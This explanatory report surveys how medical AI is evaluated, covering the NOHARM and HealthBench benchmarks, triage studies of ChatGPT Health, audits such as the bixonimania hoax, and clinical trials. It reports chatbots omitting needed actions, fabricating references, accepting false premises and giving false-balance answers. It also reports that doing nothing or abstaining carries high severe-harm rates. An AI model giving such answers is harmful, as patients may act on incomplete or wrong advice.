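This answer would pass a fact-check, which examines only the sentences an answer contains. It has no hallucinations or learned falsehoods, and citations could support every claim. To notice the omission, a checker needs a list of what the answer should have contained, which depends on the patient. The same three sentences might be adequate for a healthy adult with a stomach bug.

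### How NOHARM rates potential harm

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a test that counts omissions as well as bad recommendations. They started with 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist about a patient. They chose 100 of these, ten from each of ten specialties, and altered details to conceal the patients' identities. Specialists then picked ten small changes to each case that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history, bringing the total to 1,100 tasks.

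Eight language models suggested good and bad actions for every case, and physicians merged the suggestions into a list of 4,249 actions. Three physicians from a panel of 29, including 23 specialists, independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A 9 means that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that carrying it out could. Ratings of 8 and 2 stand for moderate harm, and 7 and 3 for mild harm. Actions rated 4 to 6 are of uncertain value and carry no harm rating. A mistake counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

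In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and preventive drugs, although guidelines call for stopping the drug after a reaction that severe.

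Physicians could not read every answer from every model, so software built on language models (Google's Gemini in the latest version) matches the answers to the physicians' ratings. The researchers compared the software with three physicians on 1,410 judgements, using a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The software's agreement with the physicians averaged 0.80, compared with 0.78 among the physicians. ARISE's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, the benchmark's public site, estimates that running a large model on the full test costs about $125 to $400.

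The main score gives severe, moderate and mild items weights of 24, 8 and 1. Suppose the physicians had listed three actions for the person with diabetes: checking glucose and ketones (rated 9), continuing insulin (9) and sipping fluids (7). The model's answer covers only the last, so its recall, the weighted share of necessary actions it includes, is

1 ÷ (24 + 24 + 1) = 2%

The answer's precision, the weighted share of its recommendations that are appropriate, is 100%, so a fact-checker would have given it full marks. Its score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 4%.

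### What "potential for severe harm" means

NOHARM also measures how often an answer contains at least one severe error. In the fourth version of the study, this rate ranged from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick, according to Klaus and MacCarthy's *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (2026). *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) reports that omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors.

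No patient received any of this advice. The rates describe what could happen if a clinician followed the model's plan without checking or adding to it. A doctor might notice that an obvious test was missing and order it. The grading software also often counts an action as omitted if the answer only implies it. Wu and colleagues warn against reading the figures as rates of harm in real care.

The 8.9% comes from cases that had all puzzled a primary care doctor enough to prompt a specialist consultation. Klaus and MacCarthy treat it as the share of GPT-5.5's health answers in general that could cause severe harm, which the study does not support. Everyday questions are probably easier. But patients may leave out a crucial fact, whereas a doctor wrote each case description in the study and the researchers added missing details where necessary.

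The benchmark also scores a policy of doing nothing, which carried potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any model tested. A model that abstained on every question would presumably do as badly. On AA-Omniscience, by contrast, abstaining is never worse than answering wrongly.

AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) reports the lowest rate, 2.9%, for LiSA, a retrieval system that answers from a medical reference collection. AMBOSS sells LiSA, but Wu and colleagues also found that specialised clinical systems, as a group, did better than general models. One reason may be their built-in instructions. General models did their best only when a prompt asked for a complete plan, while the clinical systems did not need one.

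### What changed between versions

The researchers released the first version of the benchmark in December 2025 and have since revised it substantially. The table compares the two versions. The first version's rates are calculated from the average number of cases per severe failure.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest severe-harm rate | 8.7% | 2.9% (8.9% among general models) |
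| Highest severe-harm rate | 22.2% | 24.5% |
| Doing nothing | 29% | 37% |
| Omissions among severe errors | 76.6% | More than 80% |
| Physicians taking part | 10 | 101 |

Doing nothing is the same policy in both versions, so its higher rate must come from changes to the test. Llama 4 Maverick's results also suggest that the test changed. In the first version, it was one of five models statistically tied for the lowest severe-harm rate. In the fourth, it had the highest rate, 24.5%. Competition from better models could explain its fall in rank, but not the rise in its own rate. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable within one version than across versions. Even within a version, small differences are weak evidence, because all 1,100 tasks derive from 100 cases.

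In the first version, ten internal medicine physicians wrote plans for 30 of the cases using ordinary references but no AI. On an index of avoided harm, the best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the physicians, and the weakest scored 19.2 points lower. The revised version tested 101 physicians, whose scores improved when they could consult a model. The grading may put physicians at a disadvantage, since many of the omissions, both severe and less severe, concerned counselling and follow-up, which a busy doctor might not think to write down.

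Making answers longer is not an easy fix, because in the first version, models and combinations of models that included more of the necessary actions also tended to recommend more actions of uncertain value (a correlation of −0.69 between completeness and restraint). Having a different model review the answer may work better. In the revised version, having one company's model review another's answer led to a slightly higher main score than having a model review its own, by 2.6 points, perhaps because different models miss different things. The quality of the final reviewer mattered more than whether it came from a different company.

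A model can also leave out information mainly on particular subjects. *IatroBench* (2026) rated the harm caused by omissions in 60 scenarios on a scale of 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 scored 0 in several scenarios but 4 in one about harm reduction, where the five other models scored 1 or 2. However, the researchers scored only one response per model for most scenarios, so a bad answer may not represent the model's usual behaviour.

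### HealthBench and its successor

The conversations in OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, are more like those of ordinary users. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped build its 5,000 conversations. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, listing what the answer should or should not contain and the points for each item. An answer to the person with diabetes might gain points for telling them to check their ketones and lose points for telling them to skip insulin.

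GPT-4.1 applies the rubrics. The Decoder reports that OpenAI found it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. This supports using GPT-4.1 to grade individual criteria, but does not show that the physicians listed everything important.

Scores rose quickly at first. OpenAI reported 32.0% for GPT-4o and 59.8% for o3, a later reasoning model. On HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, the two scored 0.0% and 31.6%. The survey reports that the worst of several answers to the same question scored about a third lower than the average, which would mean about 40% for a model averaging 60%.

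Worst-case scores fall as the number of attempts grows. If a model gives a dangerous answer one time in ten, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent attempts will be dangerous, although a patient who asks once faces a 10% risk. But a system that answers the same emergency question for thousands of people will regularly give dangerous answers.

The successor, *HealthBench Professional*, appeared in April 2026 and covers three kinds of work that clinicians bring to ChatGPT: consultations about patients, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations, and at least three worked on each rubric. The table shows the overall scores that The Decoder reproduced from OpenAI.

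| System | Score | Difference from physicians |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | +15.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | +4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | +2.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | +0.1 |
| Physicians | 43.7 | 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 | −7.6 |

The physicians had unlimited time and access to the web. All of these models predate OpenAI's GPT-6 series.

OpenAI designed both benchmarks and sells several of the systems tested, including the top-ranked one. Its choices could bias the results in either direction. It selected conversations that were difficult for its own models, which should lower their scores relative to competitors'. But the conversations took place in ChatGPT for Clinicians, and OpenAI may have built the product and the tests around the same idea of a good answer. That could explain part of the 11-point gap between GPT-5.4 inside the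 product and GPT-5.4 alone.

NOHARM is a partial check on the tests OpenAI made itself, since OpenAI did not create it and Google's models do the grading. GPT-5.5 had the lowest severe-harm rate of the general models on NOHARM, so OpenAI's good results do not depend entirely on those tests. NOHARM has commercial ties too, as some of its researchers have consulted for Google DeepMind or Meta.

### ChatGPT Health and four emergencies

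Many people ask a chatbot how soon they need to see a doctor. OpenAI says over 40 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every day, according to Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026). In January 2026 the company launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer version. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published the first independent safety evaluation of it in *Nature Medicine* that February, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*.

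The team wrote 60 short cases and presented each in 16 variants, for 960 responses. The variants changed details such as the patient's race and gender, barriers to care, and whether the text included a remark that might sway the judgement of urgency. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to an emergency department now. Three physicians had independently set the correct levels. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies and too urgent in 65% of non-urgent cases, but did well on the levels in between.

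The first of those figures, 52%, comes from very few cases. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined the released data and found that only four of the 60 cases had "emergency department now" as the sole correct answer. The four cases covered one asthma attack and one episode of DKA, each described once with measurements and once without. ChatGPT Health under-triaged them in 33 of its 64 responses, which gives the 52%. It did so in 28 of 32 asthma responses (88%) and 5 of 32 DKA responses (16%). Neither rate is much evidence of how it would triage strokes or heart attacks.

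The critics also questioned the instructions, which required ChatGPT Health to pick a letter, rely only on the message and ask no questions. The critics tested six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the original 60 cases, varying the wording and the form of the answer but not the medical facts. For free-text answers, two language models decided which of the four levels the advice matched.

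| Wording of the case | Form of answer | Four emergencies under-triaged | Acceptable level, all 60 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with all instructions | Letter | 17% | 82% |
| Original, without answer rules | Free text | 35% | 81% |
| Rewritten as a patient might write | Free text | 50% | 79% |
| Rewritten as a patient might write | Letter | 21% | 84% |

In free text, every answer that the graders marked as under-triage recommended care within 24 to 48 hours. For DKA without measurements, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, get medical care that day, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. This advice is close to what the answer about vomiting should have included, but the graders often marked it as insufficient because the emergency advice was conditional.

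Whether the models failed depends partly on the standard used to judge them. The asthma patient could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler, and the physician who audited the critics' results did not share the original view that this patient had to go to an emergency department at once. The physician also rated two sampled answers about the disputed cases as safe. But one physician's judgment and two sampled answers are weak evidence, and a conditional instruction protects only people who read, understand and follow it.

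Fraile Navarro and colleagues have also retreated from part of their criticism. Their March 2026 version blamed the format rather than the models' ability, based on 17 cases of their own on which models did better with natural messages. On the original cases, models did slightly worse with natural messages and free-text answers. They now conclude only that the format changes the measured result. Because each format produced new answers, they cannot separate a change in the advice from a change in how graders scored it. They never tested ChatGPT Health, so their work does not refute its poor results on asthma or its 65% rate of excessive urgency.

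OpenAI says the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026), but that doesn't address the decision whether to go to hospital, which comes before both. Sumant Ranji, a patient-safety specialist who also worked on NOHARM, argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the real test is triage in practice, where he believes human clinicians still have the advantage.

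About 60% of the free-text answers in the replication made the urgency depend on information the model had not been given, and 37% included a question for the patient. A test that ends after one message cannot show how the model would use the reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's replies in advance, so that a model that requests a glucose reading gets one and physicians can grade its next advice.

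## Audits of public chatbots and AI search answers

An audit tests a public product as an ordinary user would encounter it, including any search tools, hidden instructions and filters that the company has added. In most of the physicians' evaluations, by contrast, researchers gave the models complete written cases and fixed prompts. Outsiders conduct an audit by writing a list of questions, putting them to each chatbot and saving the answers. Some audits grade the accuracy of the answers, and others grade the sources they link to. Auditors don't need the company's permission, so they can test products whose makers publish little about them.

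An audit's result depends heavily on the questions used. Suppose a chatbot gives bad answers to 50% of questions based on popular myths and to 5% of other questions. If one in 20 questions from real users involves a myth, the overall rate of bad answers is 0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 5%, or about 7%. An audit that used only myth questions would produce a rate of 50%.

Companies also change their products without notice. When KFF, a health policy research organisation, published one user's tests of several chatbots, it cautioned that answers may vary with the user, the question and updates to the model, and that the results were not generalisable. Audits also don't track what people do after reading an answer. Someone who reads that raw milk is healthy may drink it, ignore the advice or ask a doctor.

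### Bixonimania, an invented disease

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who does medical research at Sweden's University of Gothenburg, worked with colleagues to invent an eye condition called bixonimania, which supposedly turned people's eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. She told Scientific American, for *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she wanted to show her students how chatbots could turn a loose mention online into a full-blown disease. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team published two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, where scientists post studies before peer review.

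The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024), reached the server on 15 April, was approved ten days later and went online on 26 April. The second, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), appeared on 6 May. The disease and the authors were fictional, and the lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser".

Both papers are openly fake. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* reports software that detects the disease with 92% accuracy, and calls this impressive "as this entire paper is made up". It thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab aboard the USS Enterprise and lists the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation as a funder. *Bixonimania* describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals", some with skin types Q to Z on a scale that runs from I to VI. Both papers give the wavelength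 of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is the range from green to red.

However, the abstracts contain none of the admissions. A reader who knew the subject might notice the wrong wavelengths or the impossible skin types, but the abstracts otherwise look like ordinary dermatology, as do most paragraphs in the papers. A search system that fetched only an abstract or a few passages could easily miss the sentences that reveal the hoax.

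Smithsonian magazine, drawing on an article in *Nature*, reported that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers were to direct questions about bixonimania, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

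When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania after she had ruled out the common explanations and mentioned long hours in front of a screen. A patient with pink eyelids would probably have read about several real conditions before bixonimania.

In November 2024 the invented disease bixonimania appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reports a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in India. One sentence calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cites the second preprint, whose title describes its method as "an RCT with an r-BS design". The journal retracted the paper on 30 March 2026. *Nature* published its report on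 7 April, and three days later the preprint server withdrew the second preprint, which had been online for 23 months.

Chatbots gave inconsistent answers about the invented disease in 2026. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist* reports that ChatGPT called it "made-up" on 11 March but sometimes still described it as a proposed subtype of a real condition. Copilot called it "not widely recognized" and, according to the blog Skeptophilia (2026), described information about it as "emerging". An auditor who asked ChatGPT only once could have recorded either a success or a failure.

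### Whether training or live search spread the hoax

A chatbot could have learned about bixonimania in training or found it through a live search. Osmanovic Thunström emphasises training, particularly on Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages that many developers use. She also mentions that chatbots now retrieve information from the internet in real time.

The timing suggests that the first answers came from web search rather than training data. The chatbots gave them in April 2024, within weeks of the first Medium post, but developers usually need months to collect text, train a model and release it. Another sign of search is that Copilot was part of Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

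Some answers may also have used neither route. A question about bixonimania implies that the disease exists, and models often accept false premises, as Chen and colleagues found when they asked why acetaminophen was safer than Tylenol. Copilot could have called the disease intriguing and rare without drawing on any text about it. Auditors could check for this by also asking about an invented disease that nobody had mentioned online. If chatbots described that one just as confidently, the posts and preprints would not be needed to explain the answers about bixonimania.

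Specific details are better evidence that a chatbot used the fake papers. Skeptophilia reports that Perplexity, an AI search engine, told a user that 90,000 people worldwide had the disease. The first preprint gives a rate of one in 90,000, which also works out to about 90,000 cases in a world population of about 8.1 billion. Perplexity may have converted the rate correctly or misread it, but the number probably came from the hoax either way.

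One of ChatGPT's later answers, quoted by Skeptophilia, calls bixonimania "a proposed new subtype of periorbital melanosis". Neither preprint uses the term "periorbital melanosis", but Banchhor and colleagues do, so their article may have influenced the answer. This is weak evidence, because the term is an established synonym that a model could have used without the article. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the article made the disease seem more credible to language models. The article cannot explain the first answers, which came seven months before it.

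By March 2026 the preprints had been online for almost two years, long enough to enter the training data of new models. Nobody can tell from an answer alone whether it came from training or search. The company could check its records for a search, and outsiders could compare the same model with search on and off. The source affects how quickly the error can be corrected, because a search engine can stop showing a page as soon as someone removes it, while a model may keep a learned falsehood until its developer retrains it.

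### Fifty questions for five chatbots

Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and colleagues tested chatbots on many real falsehoods, rather than a single planted one like bixonimania, in an audit that *BMJ Open* published in April 2026. In February 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each, with ten on each of cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each field rated the answers as non-problematic, somewhat problematic or highly problematic (Patient Safety Learning, 2026).

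The experts rated 49.6% of the 250 answers as problematic, including 19.6% as highly problematic, according to HealthDay (2026). *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026), in the Irish Times, highlighted that a fifth of all answers were highly problematic.

CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* explains that the researchers stress-tested the models by deliberately writing questions that would push them towards misinformation or advice against medical standards. The figures therefore don't estimate how often chatbots give bad health advice in ordinary use. The Inquirer (2026) gives two examples of the questions: whether 5G causes cancer, and how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits. The second question assumes that raw milk has such benefits, so a good answer has to challenge that assumption. Only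 two of the 250 answers were refusals, according to epocrates' *Confident answers, shaky facts* (2026).

Draelos and colleagues instead used questions from patients seeking medical advice. They found that 21.6% of Claude's answers and 43.2% of Llama's were problematic, and that 5% to 13% of answers were unsafe, depending on the model. All the rates of problematic answers were below the 49.6% in the earlier study, as one would expect with less adversarial questions, but the two studies also used different models and graders.

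The share of problematic answers in Tiller's audit varied widely by subject. epocrates reports 22% for vaccines and 26% for cancer, which together make 24 of 100 answers. The other three subjects must therefore account for about 100 problematic answers out of 150, or two-thirds. This fits the idea that models do better where authoritative text is plentiful and consistent, and worse where marketing and popular advice make up more of what people write. But different experts graded each subject, so stricter graders or harder questions could explain some of the gap.

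Some of the problematic answers may have contained few false statements. eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers* reports that many answers used hedging language that created a false balance between scientific and non-scientific claims. For example, an answer could accurately describe what raw milk enthusiasts believe and what food safety agencies advise, and so pass a sentence-by-sentence check, but still suggest that the evidence is evenly divided.

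The models in the audit were also out of date by the time it appeared. PsyPost lists them as ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. The newest came out in December 2024, more than a year before the audit's publication, and ChatGPT 3.5 dated from November 2022.

### Audits of newer chatbots

*Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, an audit from November 2026, put 11 questions about a wrist injury to four newer chatbots. Eight of the 44 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity had none.

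None of the 44 answers met the audit's definition of potentially harmful advice, but a sample that small would contain no harmful answers one time in 20 even if the true rate were about 7%. An ordinary wrist injury is also a much easier subject than raw milk or unproven stem-cell treatments, so the audit does not show that newer chatbots would pass Tiller's test. The answers were harder to read than recommended, requiring eight to eleven years of schooling by one common measure instead of six.

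Chatbots still made up references in 2026. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* tested three chatbots on questions about a common skin condition and checked whether the references they gave existed. The share of fabricated references ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, so it had fewer chances to make one up, but readers also had less to check.

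### Stem-cell questions and private clinics

A real reference can also be a poor source. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes an audit, led by health sciences professor Jeremy Snyder, of the links chatbots give people who ask about stem-cell treatments. The researchers asked six chatbots questions such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" and "Are stem cells good for autism?" They ran the questions from London, Montreal, New York, Paris and Toronto. The 540 queries produced 5,025 links, about nine per answer.

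Businesses selling treatments supplied 23.4% of the links. Research institutions supplied 49.1%, news media 11.9%, community organisations 9.7%, and governments and other public institutions only 3.7%. These shares differed greatly between chatbots.

| Chatbot | Links to for-profit medical providers |
|---|---|
| Llama | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

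All six chatbots received the same questions and could draw on much the same web, so the abundance of clinic pages cannot by itself explain why Llama linked to them so often. The way each company's system searches for and selects pages probably matters a great deal. The low figures for Claude and Grok suggest that developers can largely avoid such links.

Of the for-profit links, 17.3% led to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people. The researchers had not asked about this therapy, which has nothing to do with stem cells, and they believe the clinics created pages about stem cells purely to appear in search results. These links made up about 4% of the total, slightly more than all the links to governments and public institutions.

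Clinics that sell unproven stem-cell treatments have a reason to exaggerate, and the researchers note that such businesses have overstated the benefits, played down the risks and used scientific language to seem legitimate. Snyder worries most about desperate parents, whom some companies target. A chatbot may add to the problem by presenting a clinic's claim as established fact with a small link beside it, whereas a search engine shows the clinic's name in the list of results.

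The published figures count links, not false statements. A chatbot could cite a clinic while warning that its treatment is unproven, or repeat an exaggerated claim from a news article. The choice of measure matters. Grok, for example, had the lowest share of for-profit links here but the highest share of highly problematic answers in Tiller's audit, which tested an older version.

### A government chatbot limited to official sources

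Developers could avoid clinics and hoaxes by allowing only official sources. The US government took this approach with America.gov, which it launched on 29 September 2026. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that the chatbot bases its answers on government sources and that its developers had help from Google's Gemini and from Grok.

*I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026) reports a mix of right and wrong answers to 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects. Gounder, a physician and CBS News correspondent, points out that the chatbot's health answers cite agencies run by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. On the day the chatbot launched, Kennedy told a summit that AI could give patients a second opinion better informed than any doctor's.

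A chatbot that relies on a single official source can perfectly match the pages it cites and still give a wrong or incomplete answer if those pages are wrong or incomplete. For example, a chatbot that could cite only American agencies might never mention that British and European regulators disagree with them about acetaminophen in pregnancy.

Gounder published her results the day after the launch, and by then the chatbot had already changed. At first it contradicted some of President Trump's false claims, including that he won the 2020 election. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that it then stopped answering certain political questions, though it still debunked other claims. Legum reports that the change came within hours of the launch. These reports concern politics, but the same operator could change health answers just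 as quickly. One person's one-day test shows how the chatbot behaved at the start, and later users may get different answers.

### Where the errors came from

The bixonimania hoax is the clearest case of an error from false sources. Gemini's explanation about blue light matched the preprints' claims, so checking whether the citations supported it would not have caught the error. Preventing it would have required reading the preprints in full or giving less weight to unreviewed work. After Banchhor and colleagues cited the hoax in a peer-reviewed paper, relying on peer review was not enough either.

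Errors that come from misreading an accurate source are harder to count in these audits. Tiller's team and the wrist-injury audit graded the answers, but their published results do not trace each mistake to a page. Tests of whether cited pages support the answers suggest that misreading is common. The defibrillator answer, for example, cited a page about a different kind of device. Deleting bad pages would not prevent such errors, because the misread pages are accurate.

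Commercial sources cause a different problem. A clinic's page may mix accurate descriptions of stem cells with exaggerated claims about its own treatment, and its owners may have written it to rank well in searches. Checking the answer against the page would not catch the exaggeration, nor would a filter that looked only for fabricated research. A system would have to consider who published the page and what they were selling, but in the experiments on conflicting sources, models barely adjusted for a website's reliability on their own.

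Most real errors are harder to trace than the bixonimania claim, because the researchers who invented that condition knew every page where the claim first appeared. If a chatbot tells a parent that stem cells help with autism, the claim could come from a clinic, an overenthusiastic news story, a misread trial or the model's training data. To find out, auditors would have to save the linked pages with each answer, check the answer against them, and repeat the question with search turned off.

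## Trials with patients and clinicians

Audits and physician grading assess only the model's answer. Trials with people also record the decision someone makes after reading it, and a few follow the patient for days or weeks.

### Why a model's score does not predict its user's result

Suppose a model recommends the right level of care in 95% of cases when it reads a complete description. If only 70% of users tell it the facts that matter, and 60% of those who get the right advice follow it, the advice leads to a right decision in

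0.95 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.40

or 40% of cases. A perfect model would raise this only to 42%. Some of the other users will decide correctly on their own, so their overall accuracy will be higher than 40%. A clinician who notices the model's mistakes may even do better than the model.

Whether the model helps depends on what the same people would have done without it. Comparing people who already use chatbots with people who don't could mislead, because the groups may differ in age, education or how ill they are. In a randomised trial, researchers assign access to the model at random, so the groups are alike on average, even in respects that nobody measured. A difference in results too large to be chance therefore probably comes from access to the model. Randomised trials can still be unrealistic, though, and many use written cases instead of patients.

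### Ten scenarios and 1,298 members of the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine they were at home with a medical problem and decide what to do. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the plausible diagnoses for each scenario.

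The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would, and most used a search engine or their own knowledge. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, for 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Names a relevant condition, alone | Mentions one when talking to a participant | Right level of care, alone |
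|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, whichever model they used. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it did so in nearly half of its answers. Model users chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of their answers, about the same as the control group. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

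Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, but in only 69% of conversations. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. Sixteen began with only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant supplied more later. Participants worked from a written description, whereas a real patient would also have to notice which symptoms mattered.

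The larger drop, from 69% to under 34.5%, came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and participants had to choose among them. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so their lists were barely more accurate than the models' suggestions. Models might reduce this loss by stating which possible condition is most dangerous and what to do about it.

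Some of the models' advice was also wrong. Two participants sent very similar messages describing symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Each participant saw only one of the replies and might have found it reasonable.

Two tests without human participants were poor predictors of these results. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored over 80% on a subject where its users scored under 20%. They also used a language model to simulate patients, who outperformed the human participants by choosing the right level of care 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. The simulated patients' scores were only weakly related to human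 scores on level of care and unrelated on conditions, perhaps because a language model describes symptoms more completely than a person does.

Participants in the trial earned £2.25 and were in no pain or danger, so they may have taken less care than real patients would. The models are also old, since the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024. Newer models might lose less information, since Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that they often ask for missing facts. But nobody seems to have published a repeat of Bean and colleagues' trial with current models. A better model would change the participants' side of the exchange only if it also asked better questions and gave clearer advice.

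### An assistant for clinicians in Nairobi

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, access to a model did not significantly improve the physicians' reasoning about written cases, even though clinicians know which symptoms matter. The physicians had to decide for themselves when to consult the model and what to ask.

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, built AI Consult, an assistant that checks clinicians' notes without being asked. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year under supervision, see most of Penda's patients. Whenever one of them finishes part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the list of drugs, AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o. A green tick means GPT-4o flagged no concern, a yellow bell marks advice the clinician may open, and a red pop-up marks a serious concern.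 The clinician must acknowledge a red pop-up before continuing but still makes every decision.

In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares almost 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. The error rates in the table are calculated from the reductions that the study reports for its main period.

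| Type of error | Visits with an error, without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The tool prevented a treatment error in about one in 14 visits, but about half of the visits still contained a treatment error. The absolute rates are uncertain, because physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement beyond chance was only 0.22 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement.

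A more serious problem is that the physicians judged the notes and never saw the patients. AI Consult comments on the notes, so physicians may rate a clinician higher for writing down more after a prompt, even if the patient's treatment did not change. This is most likely in history-taking, which improved the most. Fuller notes are a less convincing explanation for a change in the drugs prescribed.

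Access to the tool alone was also not enough. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could have been due to chance. Penda then coached its clinicians and showed each of them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% among clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. The result therefore reflects both the tool and the coaching, and a clinic that only installed the software might see little benefit.

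OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Seven of the 18 authors worked there. The raters did not know who had the tool, so they could not deliberately favour it. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated the visits instead, the estimated reduction in treatment errors was 21.5%, compared with 12.7% from the physicians' ratings. A language model may give higher ratings to notes that a similar model has influenced, which is a reason to rely on the physicians' lower figure.

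Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm.

### Whether patients did better

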